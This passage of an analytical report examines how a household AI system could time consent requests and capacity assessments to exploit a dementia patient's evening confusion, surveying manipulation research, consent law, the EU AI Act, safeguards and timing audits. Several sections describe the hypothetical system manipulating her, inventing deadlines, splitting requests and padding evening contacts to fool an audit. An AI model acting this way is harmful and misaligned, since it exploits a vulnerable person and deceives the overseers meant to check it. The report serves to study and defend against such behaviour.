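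Chen and Hiniker attribute the behaviour to the way companies design companions to make money. But interviews and chat logs can't show whether a designer wrote it into the product, training on engagement produced it, or the underlying language model was imitating fiction in its training data. The researchers found participants through online forums and by contacting people who had posted about their experiences. This may have attracted people with dramatic stories, so the study shows that the behaviour happens but not how often.

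### Whether anyone has observed the whole pattern

Pandey (2026), in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces*, describes nearly the same danger the woman faces. Dark patterns are designs that trick people into choices they did not intend. Pandey suggests that reinforcement learning could time prompts for when users are tired or distracted, so that they decide without thinking. The example is hypothetical, and Pandey offers no data from a system that does this.

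Pandey also presents a tool that searches for dark patterns by sending an automated browser through websites. It can flag a prompt that appears more and more often as a user hesitates. However, an automated browser doesn't get tired, so it would probably never encounter a prompt that a website showed only to tired people. To find one, an investigator would have to use the site both when tired and when rested, or obtain the company's records of when it showed prompts and to whom.

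None of these studies documents an AI system that timed a consent request or a capacity assessment for hours when the person's capacity was low. It could have happened unnoticed, because a family or a court that saw only the final request or assessment would have little reason to suspect its timing.

Researchers have tested the necessary abilities separately, on different people and with different systems, and the connections between them are uncertain, so the results can't simply be multiplied together to give a probability. The alcohol detectors recognise drunkenness, which is not the same as incapacity. The fitness app learned when people would reply, but some of those replies could have been refusals. Williams and colleagues' models learned whom to exploit but could not choose when a conversation took place, and Sabour and colleagues' agents were given both their goal and the moment to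 pursue it.

Two of the gaps look fairly easy to close. Researchers could repeat the experiment by Williams and colleagues with simulated users who agree more readily at certain hours, reward the model when they agree, and let it choose when to ask. If its requests shifted towards those hours, the experiment would show, without risk to any real person, that training alone can produce this timing.

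An experiment with people could borrow the method of Mishra and colleagues. Healthy volunteers would wear a sleep tracker and use an assistant for some weeks. The assistant would make small, reversible requests, some at times it had learned to prefer and others at random times. The researchers would then check whether the learned times fell after short nights or late in the evening, and whether volunteers withdrew more of the agreements they had given at those times. Even a clear result would not show what happens in dementia, where people may be less able to notice or correct a bad decision.

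## Laws that limit when a person may be asked

Several branches of law restrict asking people for consent at bad moments, a practice that predates software. Most of these laws protect people who have capacity, so they are most useful against the five o'clock request, when the woman in the hypothetical case is tired but can still legally agree. They do much less about the half past six assessment.

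### Sterilisation in the United States

American doctors used to obtain consent to sterilisation from women in labour, often women who were poor or from ethnic minorities. Since 1978, federal rules have forbidden this wherever federal money pays for the operation. The rule for public health programmes, reproduced in FindLaw's *Informed consent requirement*, forbids obtaining consent while the patient is in labour or childbirth, seeking or having an abortion, or under the influence of alcohol or other substances that affect her awareness. The rules for Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, contain the same list.

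The eCFR's *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older*, part of the online edition of the US government's regulations, also requires a wait of at least 30 days and no more than 180 between consent and the operation. After a premature birth or in emergency abdominal surgery, 72 hours is enough, but a woman who gives birth early must have consented at least 30 days before her due date. A patient can therefore have the operation after an early birth if she signed the form in her seventh month, but not if she first asks for it in the delivery room.

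These rules can be applied without measuring the patient's capacity or proving what the doctor intended. Hospital records show whether she was in labour when she signed. But clinics following the rules also turn away women who have wanted the operation for years. Obstetricians have criticised the 30-day wait for that reason, especially since patients with private insurance generally don't face it. They don't because the Medicaid rule is a condition of funding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), federal money is available for a sterilisation "only if" the clinic has met the requirements.

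The short list of times when a patient may not be asked for consent leaves out tiredness, grief and pain from causes other than labour. It also does not cover a patient who gave birth an hour ago. The waiting period makes up for many of these omissions, because someone who signed at a bad time has at least a month to change her mind. But her consent stands unless she withdraws it, and a woman with dementia might not remember giving it, so the delay would protect her only if somebody raised the matter again.

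The federal rules also require a second conversation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the surgeon to certify that, shortly before the operation, he told the patient she would not lose any federal benefits by refusing, and that she appeared competent and willing. When the operation follows a birth, she may well be exhausted during this conversation. Her exhaustion matters less than it would if this were the only conversation, because her agreement at that point isn't enough without the earlier consent.

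### Adoption and sales

Adoption laws use the same technique for mothers who have just given birth. In England and Wales, under the Adoption and Children Act 2002, a mother's consent to an adoption order has no effect if she gives it less than six weeks after the birth. Illinois sets the limit at 72 hours, and consent given after that is generally irrevocable unless the mother can show fraud or duress. A mother there can make a final decision on the fourth day, while she is still short of sleep and recovering physically. The longer English period gives her more time to recover, though the child may spend those weeks in temporary care.

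The six-week rule protects a mother from agreeing too soon, but an English court can still dispense with her consent if she lacks capacity or if the child's welfare requires it. A ban on evening requests would leave a similar gap in the hypothetical case, because the system could still book the social worker for half past six even if it could no longer ask the woman to move at five o'clock.

Cooling-off periods give people time to reconsider after they have agreed. In the United States, a federal rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many sales made in their homes. In the UK, consumers have 14 days to cancel most contracts they make at home with a visiting trader, by telephone or online. If a woman signs a contract for roof repairs with a visiting salesman at seven in the evening, she can cancel the next morning without giving a reason, and nobody has to establish whether she had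 capacity when she signed. In the UK, if he doesn't tell her about this right, she may have up to 12 more months to cancel.

This protection also depends on her remembering the sale, or on somebody else finding the paperwork. If she has asked the trader to start work at once, she may have to pay for what he has done, and she can lose the right to cancel when he finishes. The right is most useful when cancelling puts her back where she was. She might cancel a contract with a care home and still have nowhere to live, because the system gave notice on her flat the evening she agreed.

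### Timing as evidence of pressure

Legislators can't list in advance every moment when it would be wrong to ask a person for a decision. Courts can take account of the moments they missed through the doctrine of undue influence, which allows a person with capacity to undo an agreement obtained by improper pressure. The best-known American case on the timing of such pressure concerned a California schoolteacher.

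According to Justice Fleming (1966) in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, police arrested Donald Odorizzi on 10 June 1964 for homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He signed his resignation the next day, and the school district accepted it two days later. Quimbee's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* reports that after he was released on bail, the district's superintendent and his school principal came to his home. They told him that unless he resigned immediately they would suspend him and publicise the proceedings, causing him "extreme embarrassment and humiliation", and that he had no time to talk to a lawyer. By his own account he had not slept for about 40 hours. The criminal case collapsed in July, but the district would not take him back.

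The trial court threw out his claim without hearing evidence, and the appeal court reinstated it. The judges did not think his account amounted to duress or fraud, but they held it could amount to undue influence if he proved it. The ruling therefore does not establish that the two officials behaved as he said.

The court's summary, reproduced by OutHistory, describes undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Its two elements are an unusually susceptible person and excessive pressure. The susceptibility can be temporary and can fall well short of incapacity. Hackard Law's *Undue Influence & Overpersuasion* quotes a later California case, *Keithley v. Civil Service Board* (1970), in which the court said that susceptibility may come from "physical or emotional exhaustion or anguish", so a person can be susceptible after a sleepless night.

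For the pressure, the *Odorizzi* court listed seven signs:

- discussing the matter at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completing it in an unusual place
- demanding that the person finish the business at once
- stressing the bad consequences of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
- leaving that person without an adviser
- saying that there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser.

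No single sign proves that pressure was excessive, but it probably was if a good number of signs occurred together. *Keithley v. Civil Service Bd* (1970), a California Court of Appeal case, involved an Oakland police officer named Liquori, whose superior wanted an answer about his future. According to the court, Liquori asked for a few hours to think and the superior refused. Liquori resigned because he was afraid of losing his wife if the affair came out. A short delay does an honest employer very little harm, so refusing one is fairly good evidence of pressure.

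The list works well against people in a hurry, but a household system has no need to hurry. At five o'clock it speaks to the woman calmly in her own living room and tells her that she can take as long as she likes. She has no adviser with her, but the conversation shows none of the other six signs unless a court also learns about the mornings when she refused, which make five o'clock look like an inappropriate time. Asking repeatedly over several weeks isn't on the list, although it may wear someone down as effectively as one long evening.

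California's legislature later adopted a broader definition, which took effect in 2014 and applies mainly to the financial abuse of older and dependent adults and to disputes over wills and trusts. Under this definition, undue influence is excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and produces an unfair result. Courts must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the outcome. Evidence of vulnerability can include impaired cognition, emotional distress, isolation and dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known of the vulnerability.

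The statute's examples of tactics are closer to the woman's situation than anything in *Odorizzi*. They include controlling a person's medication, sleep, contact with other people or access to information, and changing the person's rights at inappropriate times and places. A system that reminds her to take her tablets, books her visitors and passes messages to her family has some control over most of these. A court would also consider whether the result departs from her earlier intentions, so her morning refusals would be useful evidence.

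But the law requires an unfair result, which is harder to prove when the system is meant to help her. If the care home is good and reasonably priced, whoever is responsible for the system can argue that she got a fair bargain. It is also unclear who is responsible, since the legislature had human influencers in mind. A court would probably look to the relative or company that put the system in charge of her diary.

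The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 similarly requires authorities to consider timing when deciding whether a sales practice is aggressive. They must also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. Grief is an obvious example, and severe drunkenness could be another. The directive covers only traders dealing with consumers, so it would not apply to a daughter or social worker who chose the same moment to ask for a decision.

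### A gambler's consent to marketing

Websites collect consent at all hours, including from people who cannot think clearly about it at the time. English judges have recently disagreed about whether a person's state of mind matters when they consent.

The claimant, known in court as RTM, called himself a "recovering online gambling addict", according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). Between 2017 and early 2019 he lost large sums with Sky Betting and Gaming, which placed cookies on his devices, built a profile of him and sent him targeted marketing. He claimed that the company had no valid consent for this and that the marketing made him gamble more.

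Lord Justice Warby (2026), in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, set out how the company obtained RTM's agreement. In April 2017 RTM clicked "accept and close" on a banner about cookies. Marketing messages started that July, after the company recorded a change in his preferences that he didn't remember making. In April 2018, when new data protection rules were about to apply, the company made customers scroll through its terms and a privacy notice and tick boxes to confirm they had read and accepted them. Its records showed RTM ticked all the boxes. He said he hadn't read the notice, and that if he ticked anything it was to make the material go away.

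In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice decided in the High Court that RTM had not validly consented, though she thought the case might be finely balanced. In her view, a company could rely on a customer's actual understanding and agreement or, failing that, on the customer's free choice not to look into the matter, such as a decision not to read a notice they could easily have read. Either way, it needed adequate evidence. She accepted that the 2018 process gave the company good grounds to think that most customers had made such a choice. But RTM had not, because craving had compromised his decisions about gambling throughout the period and he saw the consent boxes as an obstacle to his next bet.

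The Court of Appeal overturned her decision in April 2026. Warby held that the test of consent in data protection law is objective. A company must show that the customer did something that signalled agreement, and that the signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. This depends on what the two sides communicated and the kind of relationship between them, not on whether the particular customer was vulnerable. For example, an employer may have too much power over its staff for their consent to be freely given.

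Warby reasoned partly from the wording of the legislation, which defines consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes, and an indication is an outward act. He also thought that companies could not comply with Collins Rice's test, because however carefully they designed their forms, some customers would have addictions they could not know about. The same problem would arise for sellers of alcohol and for customers whom a third party was blackmailing. Finally, he objected that her test treated consent as varying in quality but provided no way to measure that quality and no threshold. The law normally holds people with capacity to their unwise and even irrational decisions.

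This last objection is difficult to answer, and it also applies to the woman's agreement when she was tired. If impaired decisions don't count, somebody has to say how much impairment is too much, and capacity is the only threshold most areas of law have. But the objection is weaker when the company chose the moment, because a court could then ask what the company knew and did without assessing the customer's state of mind.

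Both the company and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had suggested that a customer's gambling problem should matter to the test of consent if the company knew or ought to have known about it. Warby rejected this as impractical and saw no basis for it in the legislation. He suggested two other ways a customer's condition might matter. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely, his click might no longer be unambiguous. A company might also be processing data unfairly if it did so "at a time when" it knew or should have known that something had compromised the customer's ability to choose. The court did not decide either point because RTM had not argued them.

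The fairness argument would suit a timed request well, because it concerns a person's state at a particular time and the other side's knowledge of it. If a household system's sensors showed that the woman was confused at six, the company behind it could hardly claim that it had no way of knowing. Companies might respond by measuring less, though the words "should have known" limit how far ignorance would excuse them. The remedy would also be narrow, because a ruling that a company had misused her data could lead to compensation but would not cancel her agreement to move.

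Gamblers have also lost with other arguments. Gough Square Chambers' *Gough Trading Law* (2026) reports another Court of Appeal case, *Gibson v TSE Malta* (2025), in which a customer argued that Betfair should have known he was a problem gambler and was liable for his losses. The court found no breach of the Gambling Commission's code of practice, and added that a breach would not have made the bets void.

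The Court of Appeal's test for consent applies for now, but the law may change again. The UK Supreme Court's case page, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), records that on 28 September the court gave RTM permission for part of his appeal. The listed issues include whether consent is purely objective and two questions about procedure.

### The EU's bans on manipulative AI

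Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to directly banning what the household system might do. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break them risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act would not normally protect a woman in England, but a company might well sell the same system in EU countries.

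Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

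The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set out the Commission's interpretation of these provisions but don't bind courts. The Commission defines disability as covering long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments, and dementia fits that description. It also counts the reduced mental abilities of some older people as a vulnerability due to age, even without dementia. The woman's evening confusion comes and goes, but it results from a lasting condition, so a system that exploited it would be exploiting a vulnerability that Article 5(1)(b) covers. One of the Commission's examples is a robot meant to assist older people that forces them into activities against their will, causing serious psychological harm.

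The ban in Article 5(1)(b) probably doesn't cover a healthy adult who is exhausted after a night shift, recently bereaved or drunk. The Commission says the ban applies only to vulnerabilities caused by age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It reads "social or economic situation" as meaning mainly fairly stable circumstances, such as extreme poverty or belonging to an ethnic minority. A lawyer might argue that the ban covers a man who is exhausted because poverty forces him to work two jobs, but that argument wouldn't extend to an equally tired, well-paid surgeon. Being drunk for one evening wouldn't count as a disability, though long-term alcohol dependence might.

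Article 5(1)(a) is more likely to cover temporary states because it protects everyone. The Commission says that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. Exhaustion, grief and drunkenness are plausible examples, though the Commission doesn't name them there. On this reading, a lending app that waits to offer a loan until its user has been drinking may be using a manipulative technique, even if every figure it shows him is correct. The Commission also lists "temporal manipulation" as a subliminal technique, but the term refers to changing how quickly time seems to pass for the user, not to choosing when to ask him something.

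Article 5(1)(a) is hard to apply to a timed request because the technique must distort behaviour by "appreciably impairing" the person's ability to make an informed decision. The app's owner could argue that the whisky caused the impairment and the app only made its request afterwards. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't contain those words and requires only exploitation, which describes a timed request much better, but it leaves out most passing states. The Commission reduces the difference between the two bans by explaining distortion in the same way for both, and its reference to situational factors suggests that using an existing weakness can be enough. But it also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, so a court could reasonably decide either way on whether Article 5(1)(a) covers a timed request.

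The guidelines give stronger protection against systems that learn bad timing by themselves. The Commission says Article 5(1)(a) applies even if no human intended the manipulation, and gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn it better feedback. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned manipulation in this way. A household system would be doing the same if it moved its requests to the evening because the woman agreed more often then. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent harm, so a company would be in a better position if it had checked for such patterns.

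A regulator would also have to assess the effect on the right person. The usual standard is the effect on an average member of the group that the system targets, and that average could hide an effect that appears in some people at certain hours. The Commission allows authorities to examine a specific individual instead when the manipulation is highly personalised. Manipulation by a system that had learned one woman's daily pattern would surely qualify.

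Significant harm may be the hardest condition to meet. The household system predicts that the move will benefit the woman, and it may be right. If she eats better and stops falling, a regulator would struggle to show that she was significantly harmed, even though she never made the decision when she was thinking clearly. The case would be much stronger if she were miserable there. The Commission says that long-lasting or irreversible harm usually counts as significant, and that a lower level of harm may be enough for older or disabled people. Asking her to take a bath at an inconvenient hour would rarely meet this standard. The system could therefore use small requests to learn when she gives way, and the harm condition would probably not be met unless regulators considered the requests' cumulative effects, which the Commission says can matter.

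The bans fit timed assessments even less well. When the system books a social worker for half past six, it influences the social worker's behaviour, not the woman's. The social worker is neither old nor disabled, so Article 5(1)(b) doesn't apply. Someone could argue under Article 5(1)(a) that the system misled the social worker into a finding she would not otherwise have made. That argument would be reasonable if the system had withheld its records of the woman's clear mornings. If it had only suggested a time, there might be no false or misleading information to complain about.

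The Act does not stop a household system from sensing these states. Its ban on AI that infers people's emotions applies only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Its introductory recitals also exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue from the meaning of emotion.

### Rules about noticing a user's state

The EU may fill some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. The European Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year, and the European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text. The planned subjects include dark patterns, addictive design and profiling that exploits people's vulnerabilities for commercial gain. If the final law defined vulnerability by a person's state at the time rather than by membership of a group, it would cover the exhausted surgeon and the drunk borrower.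 Because it would be consumer law, it would probably not apply to a council that arranged assessments through the same software.

Other governments have started to require companies to notice when a user is in a bad state. New York and California both require operators of AI companions to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, cover more than suicidal thoughts. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to be able to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotion or addiction. It also barred providers from making it hard to leave a conversation, as some of the companions described in Chen and Hiniker's interviews did.

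These rules address crises and dependence, so a user who is tired late in the afternoon but still polite would not trigger any of them. They also require companies to build some of the same detectors they would need to time requests for when users are less able to refuse. A provider that can detect when a user is too distressed to be left alone can probably also detect when she is too distressed to argue. A duty to detect distress is therefore safer if it comes with a ban on using the results to choose when to ask her for something.

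## Timing rules for an AI system

The law gives the household system considerable freedom over when it talks to the woman and when it calls in an assessor. Her family, her council and the system's developers could limit that freedom with their own rules. Those rules have to prevent a system that expects the move to benefit her from following their exact wording while still using timing to get the result it prefers.

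### Good hours by default

The simplest safeguard is to build the clinical best-time rule into the software. The system raises serious matters and books assessments only in hours when the woman follows and explains things well, and it postpones anything that can wait until then. This would stop both the request at five and the assessment at half past six. It would also cause some delay and leave her less time for herself. If she is clear from eight until two, she may not want to spend those six hours on doctors, fees and forms.

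A system could get round the rule if it decided what can wait. It might leave the care home's offer of a room until the last afternoon and then truthfully report a deadline. It could also keep to the person's good hour but schedule a bath, a blood test and a visitor first, leaving the person less able to decide. Someone outside the system should therefore confirm any claim of urgency and check when the system first learned of the deadline.

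The delay should apply only to requests the system makes of her. If she says at seven in the evening that she no longer wants to go to the home, the system should pause the arrangements at once and discuss it with her in the morning. Otherwise the system could use the rule to put off her objections.

### The same standard for yes and no

When someone refuses a proposal, people tend to look for a better time to ask again, but they accept agreement whenever it comes. Under an equal standard, if a person's capacity is too poor at a given time for a refusal to count, it is also too poor for an agreement to count. Scott and Ruck Keene think that a professional who accepts a risky refusal from someone with fluctuating capacity will probably have to explain why they thought the person was capable of deciding. The system's operator could require the same explanation for every agreement.

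Treating the two answers equally still favours the outcome of a refusal, because if nothing the woman says at six counts until morning, she spends the night at home. That default is sensible for a move to a care home, since one more night at home commits nobody to anything. It would be a bad default for a serious infection, because she would go without antibiotics while others waited for her answer. Emergencies therefore need a separate rule that others may do what is necessary until she can decide.

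The system could also word a question so that "no" favours its plan. If it has already reserved a room and asks "Shall I cancel it?", a "no" from the woman when she is tired leads to the move. A reviewer should therefore group her answers by whether they favour the plan, rather than by whether she said yes or no. If the system had dismissed as confused nine of 12 evening answers against its plan, but only one of ten in favour, her condition would be unlikely to explain the difference.

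### Someone without a stake

In the earlier formula, the system gained from the woman's worst hour because it could choose when to have her assessed. If someone with no interest in the move chooses the time and carries out the assessment, the system loses that gain and can no longer pick the strictest assessor.

Such people are expensive and hard to find. The council may save money on carers if she moves, and her daughter may be exhausted, so both may have a stake in whether she moves. A stranger with no stake may upset her, and so see her at her worst at any time of day.

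The system may still control the choice indirectly. It could fill the diary so that the social worker can only choose half past six, or request the assessment in a week when the woman has an infection. To prevent this, the assessor needs to see the whole diary and talk to people who know how she is in the mornings, and the system should have to report a concern about her capacity as soon as it arises.

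A second program could do some of this work with fewer resources. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested software that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about manipulation, such as flattery or the promotion of a brand. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that followed a partly manipulative script. Without warnings, people accepted 71.7 per cent of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Brief warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0 per cent, not clearly different from the figure without warnings. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly help either.

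Across the whole experiment, 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message. The brief warnings therefore changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation, and people still accepted more than half of the steered recommendations. The experiment did not test tired or confused users. A warning at five o'clock would also reach the woman when she is less able to act on it, so sending it to her daughter or an advocate would be better.

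It would be easier for the second program to monitor the times of requests than to judge conversations. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks cannot reliably distinguish helpful support and legitimate persuasion from manipulation. But anyone can check whether the system brought up the care home at five o'clock after she had refused on three mornings.

### Repeats, confirmation and expiry

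A limit on repeat requests prevents the system from repeatedly asking her until she agrees, or booking assessments until she fails one. For instance, it might ask about the move only once every three months unless something important has changed, such as a bad fall. But she may become more willing in the meantime without anyone knowing, so she should be free to raise the subject herself at any time.

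A system could evade this limit by dividing the request into smaller ones, asking whether she would like to see the home, then have lunch there, then try a weekend. It could also get her daughter to ask. The limit should therefore cover every request on the subject, including those other people make at the system's suggestion.

Requiring confirmation deals with agreement she gives when tired. Her agreement takes effect only if she repeats it later, at a good hour, and nobody gives notice on her flat until then. But the rule also needs a limit on how often the system can ask again. With the earlier figures, an evening request has a 9 per cent chance of leading to a confirmed yes. If the system could start again every week and her answers were independent, the chance of at least one confirmed yes within ten weeks would be about 61 per cent.

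The second conversation also has to give her a real chance to change her mind. Asking "You're still happy to go on Thursday, as we agreed?" invites her to say yes, especially if she can't remember agreeing and there are boxes in the hall. It would be better for someone else to ask her what she wants to do, make both answers equally easy to give, and treat silence as a no. Some people who have already made up their minds will find this tiresome, and a few may lose a room they wanted.

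An expiry date on findings of incapacity would prevent a finding made on one bad evening from giving other people lasting authority. When the finding lapses, the presumption of capacity returns, and anyone who still doubts her capacity must arrange another assessment at a good hour. For care decisions that arise all day, this could require many assessments, which would tire and might humiliate her. Care workers also need instructions that stay the same from one shift to the next. A reasonable compromise might be a short expiry for large single decisions and a longer one, with regular reviews, for daily care.

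An AI system could get around a finding's expiry date by acting before it. If the finding lasts until Friday, the system could arrange the move for Thursday. People relying on a short-term finding should therefore take only steps that they can undo when it lapses, unless waiting would cause serious harm.

### Terms set in advance

The woman could also set the rules herself, on a morning when she is thinking clearly. She might write that nobody should talk to her about moving after two o'clock, and that her daughter should be present when anyone asks her to confirm an agreement. Psychiatric patients have more experience with such arrangements than people with dementia do.

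An advance statement records what a person wants to happen if she later loses capacity. In England and Wales, people can make binding refusals of treatment in advance, although mental health law can override them. Doctors take their other wishes into account but are not bound by them. Section 44 of the *Mental Health Act 2025* adds the "advance choice document", in which someone with capacity sets out her decisions, wishes or feelings about possible psychiatric admission and treatment. The section requires health authorities to arrange information about these documents and help with writing them, including conversations with suitably qualified people. The Act received royal assent on 18 December 2025 (Law Society, *Patient rights strengthened under new Mental Health Act*, 2025), but section 44 was not yet in force in May 2026. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, says clinicians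 will have to take the documents into account and give a reason if they do not follow one.

There is fairly good evidence that advance statements help. *Advance Statements for Black African and Caribbean people (AdStAC)*, the plan for a south London study, cites a 25 per cent reduction in compulsory psychiatric admissions, with a plausible range of 7 to 39 per cent. Using the statements routinely is harder. Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care*, report that one London trust had helped patients write 77 of them. Staff said large caseloads left too little time, and patients doubted that anyone would find and honour the documents in a crisis.

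A self-binding directive goes further because it asks clinicians to overrule the person's later refusal. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who had been in hospital about 20 times. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat. His family recognised the early signs, but he resisted treatment and usually seemed too well for doctors to compel him. When well, he asked them to admit him by force as soon as he began talking fast, preaching or planning journeys.

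Gergel and Owen propose a procedure for such cases. While P is well, he and his clinician agree on the warning signs and the treatment, and he records them in a directive. If the signs appear, the team offers him that treatment. If he refuses it, they assess his capacity immediately, using the directive as evidence, and they can treat him by force only if he lacks capacity. He can change or cancel the directive whenever he has capacity.

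The capacity assessment matters because warning signs overlap with ordinary behaviour. Gergel and Owen describe a Dutch directive that allowed six weeks of compulsory treatment if a woman showed two of eight signs, which included buying presents and inviting people to dinner. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues compared three countries in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023) and found that only the Netherlands had specific legal provision for these directives. An independent doctor there must assess capacity, and the directive must set a maximum duration. But legal authorisation can take over four weeks, which largely defeats the purpose of early treatment. German law does not let people authorise force on their own terms. In England and Wales, a patient can only ask for an assessment under existing mental health law.

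In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed written comments from 565 people with bipolar disorder. Of these, 463 (82 per cent) supported self-binding, mostly because they thought illness distorted their decisions. Another 65 (12 per cent) rejected it, and 26 of them said that their thinking when unwell was valid. The level of support is uncertain because only 5.6 per cent of the people contacted completed the survey. The researchers also introduced self-binding by saying that "some people think" it is a good idea, and the question did not mention force.

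The main philosophical objection is that an earlier self binds a later one. P refuses treatment when he is manic, and it is not obvious why his view in March should override his view in June. Gergel and Owen answer that the wishes he has when he has capacity are the ones he keeps returning to, that he has lived through both states, and that he can revise the directive after each episode. Their procedure also never overrides a refusal he makes while he has capacity.

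This answer is weaker for dementia. *Why have I not been told about this?*, a survey of people with bipolar disorder, describes the usual criticism that people with dementia decide in advance about something they have never experienced and probably won't recover from. For now, the woman in the hypothetical case is closer to P, because on Tuesday morning someone can tell her what happened on Monday evening and she can change her instructions. If her clear mornings disappear, nobody will be able to ask her whether she still agrees with those instructions, and her contentment in the home may deserve more weight than an old document.

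Advance terms could limit every form of bad timing, but only if she writes them freely. People in all three countries told researchers that relatives or professionals might pressure a person drafting a directive, and that documents go out of date. The household system could cause both problems by helping her write the terms on a lonely Sunday and never suggesting a review. It could also insert a vague trigger, such as "if I seem unable to cope", and then decide when it applies. Someone other than the system should help her draft the terms. She should be able to add protections at any hour but remove them only when she is thinking clearly, so that at six in the evening she can forbid questions about the home but can't permit them.

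### Auditing the times of requests

An auditor can use a log of requests to check whether the system follows these rules. Suppose the system asked the woman to agree to something 40 times in three months, and 26 of those requests came after 17:00, when only a quarter of its contacts with her take place. If requests were spread evenly over its contacts, about 10 would come after 17:00, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.7. The actual number is almost six standard deviations higher. The probability of 26 or more by chance would be about one in nine million.

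This calculation treats the requests as independent. If they came from ten conversations of four requests each, the standard deviation would be about 5.5, and the excess would shrink to about three standard deviations. That is still hard to attribute to chance, but there are other innocent explanations.

The requests might have been urgent, or might have had to wait for somebody who comes in the evening. Suppose the auditor sorts them like this:

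| Type of request | Total | After 17:00 | Expected after 17:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arose in the evening and could not wait | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Needed the daughter, who makes 80 per cent of her visits after 17:00 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| All others | 18 | 6 | 4.5 |

The standard deviation for the last group is about 1.8, so six is unremarkable and the suspicion largely disappears. If instead only two requests were urgent and only four needed the daughter, three of them in the evening, then 21 of the other 34 came after 17:00, which is still about five standard deviations above the expected 8.5.

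The result therefore depends on how requests are sorted, and the auditor should check this herself. For urgency, she should find out when the need arose and what would have happened if the system had waited until morning. An evening request about a leak that started at 17:30 is easy to justify, but a form that arrived at 09:00 and wasn't raised until 18:00 needs an explanation. For availability, she can ask the daughter what times she visits and whether the requests timed around those visits needed her there.

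For comparison, the auditor can look at requests where the system has no preferred answer, such as what to order for lunch. If these are spread evenly over the day while requests that serve the system's plan cluster in the evening, the woman's routine can't explain the difference. The auditor should also check whether the system asks again later in the day when she refuses in the morning, and how often she takes back something she agreed to in the evening.

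A system could mislead an audit based on its contact times by chatting to her more in the evening. If half of its contacts came after 17:00, the expected number of evening requests would rise to 20, and 26 would look fairly ordinary. Her waking hours are a safer basis because the system has less control over them. If she is awake from 08:00 to 22:00, about 14 of the 40 requests should come after 17:00, and 26 is nearly four standard deviations above that. The auditor should also choose the cut-off time before seeing the data, because afterwards it is usually possible to find one that makes the timing look suspicious.

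Statistics can reveal a habit of abusing the timing of requests, but not an isolated case. The system could make 39 harmless requests in the morning, ask about the care home once at five in the afternoon, and easily pass a statistical check. Someone therefore has to examine the timing of each serious request individually.

### Changing the objective

Outside rules would matter less if the system had no reason to prefer her bad hours. One difficulty is that her preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person as moving between mental states and rating the same events differently in each. An AI system's actions can affect which state comes next.

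In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and rates it at minus 100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at plus 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, it scores highest over more than two steps by converting him. If it always uses his initial ratings, it leaves him alone, but if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories permanently.

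The woman's preferences could cause a similar problem. A system that counts each answer as she gives it can gain by asking in the evening. Fixing her preferences as they were on one morning in March would prevent this, but the system would then ignore a real change of mind in June. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found faults in all of them. Some encouraged influence that people would not want, and others were so cautious that in many situations the best action was to do nothing. They suspect that no definition of the best outcome will solve the problem, though they point out that people usually manage to help each other acceptably without one.

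In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A system has an incentive to control a delicate part if its action can change that part and the change can affect the system's reward. Farquhar and colleagues remove this incentive by calculating the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

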